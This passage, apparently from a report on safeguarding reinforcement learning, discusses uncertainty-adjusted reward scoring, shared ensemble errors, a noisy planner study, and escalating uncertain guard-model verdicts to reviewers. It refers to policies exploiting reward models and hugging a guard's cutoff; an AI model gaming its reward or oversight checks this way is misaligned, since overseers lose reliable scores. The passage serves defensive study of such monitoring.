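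Adjusting scores for uncertainty improves on raising the cutoff when uncertainty varies between answers, because an unfamiliar answer then needs a higher score to pass than a familiar one. But the networks in an ensemble learn from the same data and may share mistakes, in which case they agree with one another and the adjustment is small. Beigi and colleagues say this is why a defense based on disagreement between reward models missed many of their exploits.

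Too much caution can also stop a system from reaching its goal, and noisy scores alone can make it too cautious. Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints*, tested a planner that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or leaving its workspace. With exact distances, it arrived safely. When they added random noise to the distances, it never reached the goal and stayed farther from the obstacle than necessary. The same happened with a learned constraint trained on only half of the workspace. The planner broke the limits only when its model of its own speed was wrong, and then in three of five runs.

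This seems to contradict the idea that optimization exploits favorable errors. A likely explanation is that the planner judged each plan by its worst step. With independent errors at eight steps, the lowest error averages about 1.4 standard deviations below zero, so noise makes most plans look more dangerous than they are. A gate that scores each answer once doesn't have this bias. The experiment also had only five runs per setting.

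### Leaving doubtful cases to a reviewer

A developer can also send uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model. The cost depends on how many cases need this review. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained separate models to predict whether a guard model's verdict was correct. For Qwen3Guard, about 36 percent of verdicts could stand without review if the developer accepted errors in 10 percent of those. Reviewing the other 64 percent would be expensive during reinforcement learning, which may involve millions of outputs.

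The confidence level that triggers review may not carry over to new data either. *UniGuard* (2026) set this level so that a guard model would decide 80 percent of cases in the development data. Without special training to calibrate its confidence, the model decided only 34 to 42 percent of cases on three unfamiliar benchmarks. It decided those cases accurately, but most were easy. A policy that hugs the cutoff produces few easy cases, so an even larger share of its outputs would probably need review.
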